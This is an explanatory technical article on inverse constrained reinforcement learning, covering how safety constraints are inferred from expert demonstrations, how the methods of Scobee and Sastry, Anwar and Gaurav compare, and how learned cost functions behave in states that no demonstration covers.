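# Learning constraints from demonstrations, and what the learned costs say about unseen states

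## Constraints, costs and demonstrations

Inverse constrained reinforcement learning (ICRL) is the problem of inferring the rules an expert obeys from recordings of the expert's behaviour. The expert may be a human driver, or a control system that has run a plant safely for years. Often nobody has written the rules down. The aim is to give them to a new agent so that it can pursue its own task without breaking them.

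Anwar, Malik and colleagues (2021), in *Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, illustrate the idea with a cartoon. Two bridges lead to a goal, and an agent earns more reward the sooner it arrives. The lower bridge is on the shorter route, but there is a lion on it. The expert knows about the lion and takes the upper bridge. The simulator in which the new agent trains has no lion, so an agent that only maximises reward there learns to take the lower bridge, and in the real world the lion eats it. If the agent had also watched the expert, it could have noticed that the expert took the longer route despite the lower reward, inferred that something was wrong with the lower bridge, and avoided it without knowing about the lion.

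Inferring a constraint requires a *demonstration* (a recorded sequence of states and actions from an expert who respects the unknown rules) and knowledge of the reward the expert gave up. *Learning Shared Safety Constraints from Multi-task Demonstrations* (Kim, Swamy and colleagues) gives the example of a friend who makes toast or does the dishes in your kitchen and will not break your plates, even if you never mentioned them. The same rule applies to both tasks, which is a good reason to learn it separately from either one.

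### States, rewards and values

The usual model of such problems is the Markov decision process (MDP). At each time step $t$ the agent is in a *state* $s_t$, such as a position on the map, and takes an *action* $a_t$. The environment then moves it to a new state, with probabilities that depend only on the current state and action, and pays a *reward* $r(s_t,a_t)$. A *policy* $\pi$ gives the probability of each action in each state, and running a policy produces a *trajectory*, the sequence of states and actions that actually occurs. Later rewards count for less. A discount factor $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, shrinks them at every step, so that with $\gamma = 0.9$ a reward of 10 three steps away is worth 7.29 now. The agent tries to maximise its expected return:

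$$J_r(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t r(s_t,a_t)\Big]$$

A *Q-value* breaks this quantity down by state and action. $Q^\pi(s,a)$ is the expected discounted reward from taking action $a$ in state $s$ and following policy $\pi$ afterwards. Q-values at neighbouring steps have to agree with each other:

$$Q^\pi(s,a) = r(s,a) + \gamma\,\mathbb{E}\big[Q^\pi(s',a')\big]$$

Here $s'$ is the next state and $a'$ is the action the policy takes there. The algorithm starts with a guess for the Q-values and repeatedly moves the left side of the equation towards the right side. This *Bellman update* carries the reward at the goal back across the bridge one step at a time. Each estimate therefore depends partly on another estimate. If the agent has little data about $s'$, an error in the value of $s'$ also affects the value of $s$.

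### Adding a cost and a budget

A *constrained Markov decision process* (CMDP), a framework that most of this literature takes from a 1999 book by Eitan Altman, adds a *cost function* $c(s,a)$, which gives each state and action a number that counts against a safety limit, and a *budget* $d$, which is the limit. The agent must solve

$$\max_\pi J_r(\pi) \quad \text{subject to} \quad J_c(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t c(s_t,a_t)\Big] \le d$$

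Costs have Q-values of their own, with the same definition and $c$ in place of $r$.

If costs are never negative and the budget is zero, a policy can meet the limit only by never incurring a cost, which makes the limit a *hard constraint*. A budget above zero gives a *soft constraint*: the agent may sometimes enter costly states, as long as its average total cost stays within the budget $d$. *Learning Soft Constraints From Constrained Expert Demonstrations* (Gaurav, Rezaee and colleagues, 2022) explains the difference with the rule "do not use more than 3 units of energy". As a hard constraint, the rule applies to every trip, but as a soft constraint it applies only to the average, so nine trips at 2 units and one at 12 are acceptable.

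Researchers disagree about whether hard or soft constraints are right for safety. Anwar and colleagues consider only hard constraints, because safety rules often take that form. Gaurav and colleagues argue that in a random environment an agent can rarely reduce the probability of a violation to zero, which makes a hard constraint useless as a specification. In practice, Anwar and colleagues' method for learning hard constraints trains its policies under a soft one. It represents the constraint with a *feasibility classifier*, a neural network whose output between 0 and 1 estimates whether a state and action are allowed, and uses one minus the output as the cost. Because the output never reaches 1, every action has a positive cost and no policy could satisfy a budget of zero. They therefore set a very small positive budget, which makes the constraint soft.

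Multiplying the cost function and the budget by the same positive number leaves the constraint unchanged, as Gaurav and colleagues note. A learned cost of 0.4 at some state therefore means little without the budget.

Most algorithms solve a CMDP by turning the limit into a price, the *Lagrange multiplier* $\lambda$:

$$\min_{\lambda \ge 0}\,\max_\pi\; J_r(\pi) - \lambda\,\big(J_c(\pi) - d\big)$$

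The algorithm trains the policy on reward minus $\lambda$ times cost, raises $\lambda$ if the policy exceeds the budget, lowers it (never below zero) if the policy is under budget, and repeats. Suppose the route over the lower bridge earns a reward of 10, the longer route earns 9, and crossing the lower bridge has a cost of 1 against a budget of zero. Then $\lambda$ rises from zero until it passes 1, after which the longer route scores higher.

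The method is still in everyday use. *SGPC* (2026) describes it as training one Q-function for reward and another for cost, then updating the policy and the multiplier in turn. The policy may break the limit until $\lambda$ settles, and *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs* (2025) notes this about early implementations. Gaurav and colleagues found that the method can also oscillate, so they chose a different optimiser.

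### Copying actions, inferring rewards, inferring constraints

*Imitation learning* uses demonstrations most directly. In its simplest form, behaviour cloning, the learner fits a policy that predicts the expert's action from the state. Hugessen, Wiltzer and Berseth, in *Simplifying Constraint Inference with Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, list the drawbacks: small errors take the agent into states the demonstrations do not cover, where it makes larger errors; the learned policy generally cannot outperform the expert; and a new task needs new demonstrations.

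*Inverse reinforcement learning* (IRL) looks for a reward function under which the expert's behaviour would be optimal. The agent can then optimise that reward, including in states the expert never visited.

ICRL usually takes the reward as known and instead searches for a constraint, in the form of a cost function under which the expert's policy earns the most reward of any policy that stays within the cost budget. Anwar and colleagues distinguish "do this", which a designer can often write down easily, from "do not do that", which is worth learning. The typical algorithm alternates between training a policy under the current constraint and revising the constraint until the policy reproduces the demonstrations.

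Some work in the area does not fit this description. *Learning Safety Constraints from Demonstrations with Unknown Rewards* (Lindner, Chen and colleagues, 2024) does not assume a known reward and instead uses several demonstrators who share constraints but have different rewards. *Learning to maintain safety through expert demonstrations in settings with unknown constraints* (Papadopoulos and Vouros, 2026) learns a policy directly, without trying to recover the constraint, from Q-values that combine reward with an estimate of each state's safety.

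### Why one behaviour has many explanations

The reward is assumed to be known because behaviour alone does not show whether an expert avoids an action because it is unrewarding or because it is forbidden. *Identifiability and Generalizability in Constrained Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2023) gives an example with one state, two actions with rewards 0 and 2, and a rule that the agent may take the better action at most three quarters of the time. The expert also gets a bonus for randomness, so it takes both actions but favours the better one. It would take the better action about 88% of the time without the rule, and takes it 75% of the time with the rule. But an expert under no rule would also take it 75% of the time if the two rewards differed by $\ln 3$, about 1.1. Under the rule, any larger difference also produces 75%. An observer who sees only the 75% therefore cannot tell whether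 the expert has a mild preference and no rule, or a stronger preference limited by the rule.

Inferring only a reward can cause a more serious problem here. Without the bonus for randomness, the best policy that satisfies the constraint is still the mixture of three quarters and one quarter. A reward function can make that mixture optimal only by making the two actions equally good, and then taking the restricted action every time is also optimal. Lindner and colleagues prove more generally that in some CMDPs, every reward function that IRL could return has optimal policies that break the constraints.

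Knowing the reward removes much of this ambiguity, but the expert's detour can still be explained as either a prohibition or a penalty. *A Comprehensive Survey on Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2024) gives an example similar to the two bridges, in which a shorter path is worth 10 and a longer one 9, yet the expert always takes the longer path. A learner could conclude that a state on the shorter path is forbidden, or that it carries a penalty of, say, 1.5, which reduces the path's value to 8.5. Both explanations fit the data perfectly. In a new environment where the longer path earns only 8, the prohibition would still keep the agent off the shorter path, but the penalty would not, because 8.5 is more than 8.

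*Understanding Constraint Inference in Safety-Critical Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Yue, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested the two accounts in four small grid worlds, each with a second version that had noisier movement and a larger reward at the goal. In the second versions, policies built on learned penalties became unsafe, while those built on learned costs stayed safe, although the costs took longer to learn. The paper also proves that, for hard constraints, the protection carries over wherever the forbidden regions of the two environments overlap, but this guarantee does not hold for soft constraints.

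Hugessen and colleagues, however, show that if the learner may scale its cost function freely, the multiplier $\lambda$ becomes redundant and ICRL reduces to IRL. Their simpler method matched or outperformed earlier ones on a set of simulated control tasks. The two results are compatible because a penalty and a prohibition can be equivalent in the environment where the learner fitted them but not in another.

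Similarly, two learned constraints can work equally well in the original task but differ when transferred to other agents. Anwar and colleagues trained Ant, a simulated four-legged robot, to respect an expert's rule against moving too far backwards. Their method, ICRL, and another based on adversarial imitation both matched the expert. They then gave each learned constraint to two new agents, a simple point robot and an Ant with two disabled legs. Agents under the ICRL constraint again reached expert level. Agents under the other constraint committed no violations but earned less reward than agents that ignored the rule, apparently because the constraint ruled out far too much.

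### No labelled violations, and two kinds of gap

Constraints are hard to learn from demonstrations because demonstrations show only allowed behaviour. An ordinary classifier learns to separate allowed from forbidden behaviour using labelled examples of both.

Learners therefore use other sources of behavior to contrast with the demonstrations. *Learning Unknown Constraints without Unsafe Data via Optimality and Counterfactual Regularization* (Zhang, Chou and Chiu, 2026) reports that most ICRL methods let the learner explore, which may itself involve violations, and that the main offline method uses a second dataset from policies that may have broken the rules. The paper's own method uses a learned model of the environment to generate *counterfactual trajectories*, which are paths the expert could have taken but did not. None of these sources comes with labels, so when the learner takes a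 path that the expert did not, that path may be forbidden, or the expert may just have preferred another.

If the cartoon had a third bridge far upstream, on a longer route than the other two, the expert would have no reason to cross it, with or without a lion. The expert's detour is therefore evidence of a lion on the lower bridge but not evidence either way about the third. Kim and colleagues state the general problem that demonstrations give no reason to prefer one of two candidate constraints when the two differ only in places the expert never goes. A learned cost function will still return a value for the third bridge.

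The *support* of the demonstrations is the set of states and actions that the expert's behaviour reaches. An *unseen state* is one that no demonstration visits. It remains unseen even if the learner visits it many times in training, because the learner finds out from those visits where actions lead and what reward they bring, but not whether the expert would have allowed them.

Researchers use the word "gap" for two easily confused differences between demonstrated and other behaviour. The *coverage gap* is the distance from a state to the nearest demonstrated state, which depends on whether distance is measured in metres, joint angles or the features of a neural network, for example. The *margin* is the difference in cost or value that a method requires between demonstrated behaviour and everything else. Papadopoulos and Vouros are concerned with value, and warn that a policy will drift into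 doubtful regions if actions outside the demonstrations have much higher expected reward than those inside. They therefore keep the Q-values of unseen states, in expectation, no higher than those of demonstrated states.

The coverage gap and the required margin don't determine each other. A point ten centimetres beyond the edge of a cliff path has a tiny coverage gap but needs an enormous margin. An empty field a kilometre away has a large coverage gap and may need no margin.

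## Making demonstrated behaviour low-cost

A cost function explains an expert if it meets two conditions. The expert's policy $\pi_E$ must stay within the budget $d$, and any policy that would earn more reward must go over it:

$$J_c(\pi_E) \le d \qquad\text{and}\qquad J_c(\pi) > d \;\text{ whenever }\; J_r(\pi) > J_r(\pi_E)$$

The first condition requires demonstrated behaviour to have low cost. On its own it restricts the cost function very little, since a cost of zero everywhere satisfies it. The second condition rules out zero cost everywhere whenever the expert gave up some reward, but many other cost functions still satisfy both conditions. One example is a cost function that forbids everything the expert did not do. It satisfies both conditions, at least when the expert always takes the same action in the same state, because the new agent can then only copy the expert.

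A stranger solution appears in a proof by Gaurav and colleagues. Suppose that rewards are never negative, and make the cost of each state and action proportional to its reward:

$$c(s,a) = d\,\frac{r(s,a)}{J_r(\pi_E)}$$

The expert's cost then equals the budget, and any policy that gets more reward than the expert exceeds it. If the route over the upper bridge gets a reward of 9 and the route over the lower bridge gets 10, the lower route has a cost of $1.11d$, which is over the budget. This function contains no information about lions. It only prohibits getting more reward than the expert did, and it would fit an expert who took the longer route for any reason.

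Even the true cost function has equivalents that assign the cost to different steps. Gaurav (2025), in *Techniques to learn constraints from demonstrations*, adds $\gamma\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$ to the cost of each step from $s$ to $s'$, where $\Phi$ is any function of the state. Along a trajectory these terms cancel except at the start, so a fixed correction to the budget restores the original constraint. For example, suppose $\gamma = 1$, $\Phi$ is 1 on the path just before the lower bridge and 0 elsewhere, and the original function assigns a cost of 1 to stepping onto the bridge. The altered function permits the same policies, but it assigns 1 to stepping onto the path, 0 to stepping from there onto the bridge, and $-1$ to turning back.

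The demonstrations don't determine which constraint set to choose, so the choice requires a preference. Most of the field prefers the *minimal constraint set*, which contains the fewest prohibitions that suffice to explain the expert's behaviour. At the other extreme, the *maximal constraint set* forbids everything the expert did not do. *Provably Efficient Exploration in Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2024) characterises all the cost functions compatible with an expert, but describes the minimal set as the aim of ICRL. Liu and colleagues illustrate the preference with an expert who detours around the middle row of a grid. A prohibition on the middle row explains the detour. Prohibitions on the top and bottom rows are also compatible with it, but the minimal set omits them because they hardly affect what the agent does, so their omission is not evidence that those rows are safe.

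### The most likely constraint

Scobee and Sastry (2019), in *Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, chose the constraint that makes the demonstrations most probable. They used the maximum entropy model that Brian Ziebart and colleagues had introduced for inverse reinforcement learning in 2008, which assumes that the expert is good but not perfect. The expert takes each feasible trajectory $\tau$ with probability proportional to $e^{R(\tau)}$, where $R(\tau)$ is the trajectory's total reward, so one extra unit of reward makes a trajectory about 2.7 times as likely. The scale of the rewards determines how close to perfect the expert is. The formula is exact only when actions have deterministic outcomes.

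A constraint $C$ in this method is a set of forbidden state-action pairs. It can rule out a state, an action, or a feature that several of them share. Scobee and Sastry give the example of a general model of cars that allows speeds up to 500 km/h and accelerations up to 12 m/s². On a particular road, a speed limit of 100 km/h removes states from the model, and a weak engine that manages only 4 m/s² removes actions. Any trajectory that contains a forbidden pair has probability zero, and the remaining trajectories share the probability between them. Their weights add up to

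$$Z(C) = \sum_{\tau \text{ avoids } C} e^{R(\tau)}$$

For $N$ independent demonstrations $\tau_1,\dots,\tau_N$ that all avoid $C$, the likelihood is

$$P(\tau_1,\dots,\tau_N \mid C) = \prod_{i=1}^N \frac{e^{R(\tau_i)}}{Z(C)}$$

If even one demonstration contains a pair that $C$ forbids, the likelihood is zero. Scobee and Sastry assume that all candidate constraints are equally plausible beforehand, so the most probable constraint is the one with the highest likelihood. The rewards in the numerator do not depend on $C$, so only a smaller $Z(C)$ can raise the likelihood, provided $C$ excludes no demonstration.

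Adding the constraint $C$ reduces $Z$ by a fraction $1 - Z(C)/Z(\varnothing)$, which is the probability that an unconstrained expert would have taken a trajectory that $C$ forbids. The best constraint therefore maximises this probability while still allowing every demonstration.

Suppose three routes lead to a goal. The short one has a reward of −2, the middle one −3 and the long one −5. The expert takes the middle route three times. Each route's weight is the exponential of its reward, so the weights are $e^{-2} = 0.135$, $e^{-3} = 0.050$ and $e^{-5} = 0.007$. With no constraint, the middle route has probability $0.050/0.192 = 0.26$.

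| Forbidden routes | Probability of one demonstration | Probability of all three |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.26 | 0.02 |
| Short | 0.88 | 0.68 |
| Short and long | 1 | 1 |

Forbidding the short route raises the likelihood enormously, which is the desired inference. Forbidding the long route as well raises it to its maximum, although an expert who was free to take the long route would still have produced these three demonstrations about two times in three. The evidence against the long route is very weak, but an extra prohibition never lowers the likelihood unless a demonstration violates it. Scobee and Sastry point out that this problem is general. If the method can forbid any set of state-action pairs, the likelihood is always highest when it forbids every pair absent from the demonstrations.

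### One prohibition at a time

Scobee and Sastry consider three ways to avoid this problem. A designer who knows the system can restrict the search to a library of plausible constraints. A penalty on the size of the constraint set would also work, but the number of combinations to compare grows exponentially with the number of states, actions and features. They chose to add constraints one at a time and stop early.

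The greedy algorithm starts with no constraints. For every state, action and feature, it calculates the share of trajectories that would include it at least once if the expert were unconstrained. It forbids the one with the largest share among those that appear in no demonstration, then recalculates the shares under the new constraint and repeats. Finding the best combination of constraints directly is a version of an NP-hard problem, so it is too slow in practice for large cases. After two steps, the greedy algorithm is guaranteed to have removed at least 75% of the probability that the best pair of constraints would remove, and the guaranteed share never falls below about 63%, however many steps follow.

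The algorithm stops when a further prohibition would reduce the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence by no more than a chosen threshold. The KL divergence measures how far the model's predicted trajectories are from those in the demonstrations. In the example with three routes, it is $-\ln p$, where $p$ is the probability of the middle route. Prohibiting the short route reduces it from 1.35 to 0.13, and then prohibiting the long route reduces it to 0.

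The last step, forbidding the long route, gains only 0.13, so whether the algorithm takes it depends on the threshold. It would at 0.1, the threshold Scobee and Sastry used in their experiments, but not at 0.2. The outcome depends just as much on how good the expert is assumed to be. Doubling all three rewards models an expert who is closer to perfect and so less likely to take the long route by chance. Forbidding that route then gains only 0.02, and the algorithm leaves it open at either threshold.

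They preferred the KL divergence to the likelihood because the likelihood depends on the number of demonstrations. The drawback is that three hundred trips over the middle route lead to the same decision about the long route as three trips do, although under the model, three hundred trips that never use the long route would be overwhelming evidence that something keeps the expert away from it.

The first test was a 9-by-9 grid with moves in eight directions, where the expert wants a short path from the bottom-left corner to the bottom-right. From 100 demonstrations, the algorithm correctly identified a forbidden feature, a forbidden action and forbidden states. It missed a rule against moving diagonally up and left, because an expert heading for the bottom-right corner would rarely make that move anyway. The share of false prohibitions fell with more demonstrations and rose with lower thresholds.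 With fewer than ten demonstrations and a very low threshold, the model matched the demonstrations closely even though many of its prohibitions were false, so a close fit to so few demonstrations is weak evidence that the learned constraints are correct.

For the second test, Scobee and Sastry divided a floor into one-foot squares and had 16 volunteers walk around an obstacle on it. They had already learned a reward from people crossing the same floor without the obstacle. The algorithm found the obstacle in the middle but did not mark every square the obstacle covered, though the squares it marked made the others unlikely to be visited. It also marked three free squares. A lower threshold would have captured more of the obstacle at the risk of marking more free squares.

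### A feasibility classifier

An algorithm that checks every state and action in turn cannot handle a robot whose joint angles vary continuously. It also needs to know how the environment responds to each action. Anwar and colleagues removed both limits by replacing the list of prohibitions with their feasibility classifier, $\zeta_\theta(s,a)$, where $\theta$ stands for the weights of the neural network. The feasibility of a trajectory, $\zeta_\theta(\tau)$, is the product of the values at its steps, so a single step with a value of 0.01 is enough to make the whole trajectory nearly infeasible. With this product in place of the yes-or-no test, the average log-likelihood of a demonstration becomes

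$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^N \big[R(\tau_i) + \log \zeta_\theta(\tau_i)\big] - \log \int e^{R(\tau)}\zeta_\theta(\tau)\,d\tau$$

The integral is the continuous counterpart of $Z(C)$. To train the network one needs the gradient, which gives the direction in which to change $\theta$. The rewards of the demonstrations do not depend on $\theta$ and drop out. Because $\nabla\zeta = \zeta\,\nabla\log\zeta$, the gradient of the last term is an average of $\nabla\log\zeta_\theta(\tau)$ in which each trajectory has the weight $e^{R(\tau)}\zeta_\theta(\tau)$ divided by the integral. That weight is the probability that an agent under the current constraint takes the trajectory. If angle brackets stand for an average over trajectories, the result is

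$$\nabla_\theta \mathcal{L} = \big\langle \nabla_\theta \log\zeta_\theta \big\rangle_{\text{expert}} - \big\langle \nabla_\theta \log\zeta_\theta \big\rangle_{\text{learner}}$$

The expert term raises feasibility along the demonstrations, and the learner term lowers it wherever the current policy goes. The two terms cancel where they overlap, and training has converged when the averages match.

Suppose each of the three routes has its own feasibility, and all three start equal. The push on the logarithm of each feasibility is the share of demonstrations that take the route minus the share of the learner's trajectories that take it, which gives −0.71 for the short route, +0.74 for the middle one and −0.04 for the long one. The short route therefore loses feasibility about twenty times as fast as the long one. When the short route is almost closed, the learner takes the long route 12% of the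 time, and the push on the long route becomes −0.12. That push stays negative until the learner stops taking the long route, so the neural version also tends towards the maximal set.

Anwar and colleagues counter this pull with a *regulariser*, an extra term in the training objective that favours simpler answers:

$$-\delta \sum_{\tau} \big|1 - \zeta_\theta(\tau)\big|$$

The sum runs over the demonstrations and the learner's own trajectories, and $\delta$ was 0.5 or 0.6 in the experiments. The term rewards the network for outputting values close to 1, which favours few constraints. It sets no direct target for states that neither the expert nor the learner visits.

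Anwar and colleagues' choice of learner also weakens the pull. The maximum entropy model requires the policy to keep some randomness, but they set the bonus for randomness to zero in all their experiments. A policy trained for reward alone switches to the middle route once the short one is closed. Apart from exploratory noise, it then never tries the long route, so the classifier gets almost no signal about that route in either direction.

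Training alternates between the two networks. The algorithm trains a policy with the classifier fixed, then collects trajectories from that policy and uses them to update the classifier. Because policy training is the slow part, it updates the classifier up to ten times before training the policy again. After the first update, the trajectories come from a policy trained under a slightly outdated constraint. The algorithm corrects for this by weighting each step by the ratio of its new feasibility to its old one, and it stops the updates early if the old and new policies would differ too much. In tests with the simulated robot HalfCheetah, both the weighting and the early stopping were important.

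The learner reached the expert's level in all three environments with few demonstrations. In LapGridWorld, an agent on a rectangular track earns 3 points each time it moves onto a tile with a dollar sign. The designer wants it to go round clockwise, but an agent that only maximises reward steps back and forth on one dollar tile and earns more than the expert. One demonstration of 200 steps was enough to teach the rule. In HalfCheetah, which has 18 state variables and 6 action variables, the learner had 10 demonstrations of 1,000 steps each. Ant, with 113 state variables and 8 action variables, needed 45 demonstrations of 500 steps each. Both robots earn reward for distance in any direction and move backwards more easily, so the hidden rule barred positions below −3.

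The adversarial imitation baseline did so too, although its constraint later transferred badly. Another baseline, a plain classifier that separates the expert's trajectories from those of an unconstrained agent, did much worse from the start. This suggests that alternating between fitting the constraint and training a policy matters, since each new policy reveals another shortcut that the constraint still allows. Researchers still use this scheme. *Learning Neural Control Barrier Functions from Expert Demonstrations using Inverse Constraint Learning* (2025) fits a classifier that separates the learner's states from the expert's as sharply as possible, then trains a new policy constrained by it.

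### Soft constraints

Both methods so far assume hard constraints. The extension by Gaurav and colleagues learns a soft one . It keeps a growing collection $\Pi$ of policies. In the policy step, the algorithm finds the policy with the highest reward that the current cost function allows and adds it to $\Pi$. In the constraint step it chooses a new cost function:

$$c \leftarrow \arg\max_c \, \min_{\pi\in\Pi} J_c(\pi) \quad\text{subject to}\quad J_c(\pi_E) \le d$$

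This raises the minimum cost among the policies in the collection as far as possible while keeping the expert's cost within the limit. Any policy that differs from the expert's eventually exceeds that limit, and the next policy step has to find a different one.

Gaurav and colleagues prove that the process ends with a policy that generates the same trajectories as the expert, provided that rewards are non-negative, the number of policies is finite and no other policy earns exactly the expert's reward. For contradiction, suppose the process has stopped at a policy that is not the expert's. The expert was within budget at every policy step, so each policy in $\Pi$ must have earned more than the expert. A cost function proportional to reward would therefore put all of these policies over budget, and the constraint step would have found that function or a better one. The final policy would then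 have been over budget, so the process could not have stopped there. The theorem covers only behaviour, and its proof uses a cost function that has nothing to do with safety.

The practical algorithm lacks even this guarantee. It maximises the cost of a weighted mixture of past policies, which is easier to compute than the minimum over all of them, and adds a penalty when the expert's cost exceeds the budget. The weights favour policies and trajectories unlike the expert's, because otherwise these two terms would push the costs of the same states in opposite directions. Liu and colleagues warn of the same conflict in Anwar and colleagues' method, where it can slow training and lead the classifier to mark safe states as infeasible.

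In simulations the true constraint is known, so Gaurav and colleagues could measure the mean squared error of each learned cost function:

| Environment | Adversarial imitation | Anwar and colleagues | Gaurav and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grid world A | 0.31 | 0.11 | 0.08 |
| Grid world B | 0.25 | 0.21 | 0.04 |
| Cart-pole, move right | 0.12 | 0.21 | 0.02 |
| Cart-pole, middle | 0.25 | 0.27 | 0.08 |
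| Ant | 0.17 | 0.41 | 0.07 |
| HalfCheetah | 0.20 | 0.35 | 0.05 |

The soft method has the lowest error in every case. The error of 0.41 for Ant is no better than the roughly 0.40 that a cost of zero everywhere would have scored on the same range of positions. Gaurav and colleagues had made the task harder by moving the wall from −3 to −1, and they concede that the older method may need more careful tuning for each constraint, so the comparison does not settle how well that method can perform.

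In HalfCheetah, the older method's cost function had seven times the error of the newer method's. Results varied a lot between runs, but on average the older method's policy visited states in proportions closer to the expert's. How well a policy matches the expert's behaviour is therefore weak evidence of how well the method recovered the expert's constraint, and vice versa.

The budget $d$ also affects the learned costs. When Gaurav and colleagues raised it from 0.99 to 2.99 and 5.99 in the grid worlds, the learned function gave a high cost to more states and its error grew. Their network's output cannot exceed 1, so it cannot match a larger budget simply by scaling up the same costs. A larger budget lets the expert visit more high-cost states, and the constraint step raises costs until the expert has used up the budget. The right budget cannot be inferred from the demonstrations. For the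 cart-pole tasks, Gaurav and colleagues chose between 30 and 50 by trial.

The three methods were also applied to about 100 recorded highway trajectories, where nobody knows the true rule. All three learned that faster cars need more room, with 60 to 80 metres between the centres of successive cars at 72 km/h. But both older methods also gave high costs to some very large gaps, including gaps that drivers in the data had kept. A constraint that forbids a driver from staying far behind the next car is plainly wrong. The soft method avoided this error because it explicitly limits the cost of the expert's own trajectories.

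### When a demonstration breaks the rule

Everything above assumes that the expert obeyed the constraint. In Scobee and Sastry's method, a single lapse rules out the constraint the expert broke. If the three-route example had a fourth demonstration in which the expert took the short route, any constraint forbidding that route would give the data a probability of zero, so the algorithm could not choose it. Forbidding the long route, the only option left, would reduce the KL divergence by 0.04, which is below the threshold of 0.1. The algorithm would therefore infer no constraint at all, where before it inferred "avoid the short route".

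The feasibility classifier responds less strongly. Without the regulariser, training in the same example settles when the learner takes the short route one time in four, as the demonstrations do. If the middle route has a feasibility of 1, the short route must then have a feasibility of 0.12. This heavily discounts the short route but no longer prohibits it, so a large enough reward on that route in a new environment would outweigh the discount.

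A soft constraint can allow some lapses if the designer sets the budget high enough. For example, a budget of 1 allows a cost of 4 on one trip in four. But a high budget has the drawbacks already described. If the demonstrations are suboptimal, Gaurav and colleagues expect their method to find a different constraint, under which the flawed behaviour is optimal.

Some noise can even make the learned cost function more accurate. Gaurav and colleagues made the floor of grid world A slippery, so that the agent sometimes moved in a random direction. When the agent slipped 10% of the time, the error of the learned cost function fell from 0.08 to 0.02, apparently because the agent visited more states during training. The error returned to 0.08 when it slipped half the time. But an expert who slips is still trying to obey the rule. *Benchmarking Constraint Inference in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*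 (2022) tested actual violations by inserting random actions while generating the expert's data. As violations in the data increased, the learned policies broke the true constraint significantly more often and earned less reward. Methods based on adversarial imitation and on a plain classifier deteriorated most. The paper leaves the design of a robust method as an open problem.

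## What a learned cost says about states without data

A feasibility classifier learns from two sets of samples, the demonstrations and the learner's trajectories. The states of a task therefore fall into three groups. *Expert states* appear in the demonstrations, *learner-only states* appear only in the learner's trajectories, and *unvisited states* appear in neither.

In the gradient that Anwar and colleagues use, the push on a state's feasibility is the expert's share of visits to it minus the learner's. Suppose the classifier were a table with a separate entry for each bridge in the lion cartoon, including the one far upstream that nobody has a reason to cross. Early in training, when the learner still takes the shortest route, the push is $1 - 0 = +1$ for the upper bridge, $0 - 1 = -1$ for the lower bridge and $0 - 0 = 0$ for the upstream one. The upstream bridge keeps its initial value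 however long training lasts. The regulariser does not change that value either, because it covers only the expert's and the learner's trajectories.

A neural network uses the same weights for every state instead of storing a separate entry for each, so training it to raise the output at the upper bridge and lower it at the lower bridge also changes the output at the upstream one as a side effect. A network that receives each bridge's position along the river might extend the trend and rate bridges as safer the further upstream they are, although nothing in the data supports this.

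The same hole appears in the theory of an ideal classifier. Qadri, Swamy and colleagues (2025), in *Your Learned Constraint is Secretly a Backward Reachable Tube*, show that the best possible classifier between learner states and expert states assigns each state $s$ the cost

$$c(s) = \log\frac{\rho_L(s)}{\rho_E(s)}$$

where $\rho_L(s)$ and $\rho_E(s)$ measure how often the learner and the expert visit $s$. If the learner visits a state ten times as often as the expert, the cost is 2.3. If only the learner visits it, the cost is infinite. If neither does, the formula gives zero divided by zero, which has no value.

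Qadri and colleagues' main theorem excludes this case by assuming that the learner has some chance of reaching every state, and that the expert has some chance of reaching every state from which failure is still avoidable. Under these assumptions, the classifier recovers exactly the *backward reachable tube*, the set of states from which failure can no longer be avoided. They concede that such coverage is difficult to guarantee in practice. In their simulations of a car avoiding a round obstacle, they had about 200 demonstrations with different starts and goals, and they attribute the remaining classification errors to places where the expert's demonstrations were too sparse.

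### A one-dimensional example

Suppose that a state is a single number $x$, that the expert's data lie between 0 and 1, and that the learner's lie between 2 and 3. A logistic classifier might fit these data with

$$\zeta(x) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(6-4x)}}$$

The expression $6-4x$ is the *logit*. The classifier leans towards "allowed" where the logit is positive and towards "forbidden" where it is negative.

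| $x$ | Data | Logit | Feasibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| −10 | none | 46 | $1 - 10^{-20}$ |
| 0 | expert | 6 | 0.998 |
| 1 | expert | 2 | 0.88 |
| 2 | learner | −2 | 0.12 |
| 3 | learner | −6 | 0.002 |
| 10 | none | −34 | $2\times10^{-15}$ |

The classifier's most confident predictions are at −10 and 10, where it has no data. Its confidence grows with distance because the logit is a straight line, and the slope of that line comes entirely from separating 1 from 2. In networks built from rectified linear units, a standard choice, the logit also eventually becomes a straight line along any straight path away from the data. Unless that line is flat, the output goes to 0 or 1.

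The logit $4 - 3(x-0.5)^2$ also separates the two stretches and, if the samples are evenly spread, fits both slightly better than this line. At $x=-10$ it is about −327, so it classifies the state as almost certainly forbidden, even though the data are the same.

Other models return to 0.5 away from the data. One example has a logit made of two bumps, $4e^{-(x-0.5)^2/2} - 4e^{-(x-2.5)^2/2}$. It gives 0.97 in the middle of the expert's data, 0.03 in the middle of the learner's, and almost exactly 0.5 at −10 and 10. This better reflects the lack of data, but it is still ambiguous, since a state that the expert and the learner visit equally often also gets 0.5. Distinguishing a lack of data from conflicting data requires a separate measure of uncertainty. The designer still has to decide what the agent should do at 0.5.

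### Three kinds of error

If the learned cost of a state is too high, the agent avoids a safe state and loses reward, and if it is too low, the agent may enter a forbidden one. Even when the cost is correct, the agent may enter a forbidden state because its Q-value is too high. Suppose a known route scores 9, and an unseen route has a true reward of 8 and a correct cost of 0.5. With a multiplier $\lambda$ of 4, the unseen route should score $8 - 4\times0.5 = 6$. If the agent overestimates the reward as 12, the route scores 10 and the agent takes it.

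Training corrects wrongly allowed states more readily than wrongly forbidden ones. Suppose the classifier wrongly allows $x=-10$ and there is reward there. The learner visits the state, observes the actual reward, and corrects the Q-value. Its visits also make $x=-10$ a learner-only state, which the classifier begins to forbid. But if the classifier wrongly forbids $x=10$, the learner stays away and collects no new data there, so the error can last throughout training. A cost that is too low also persists in states that the training task gave the learner no reason to visit, and it becomes dangerous when a new task does. A learner that trains offline, on a fixed set of recordings, cannot visit states to correct either kind of error.

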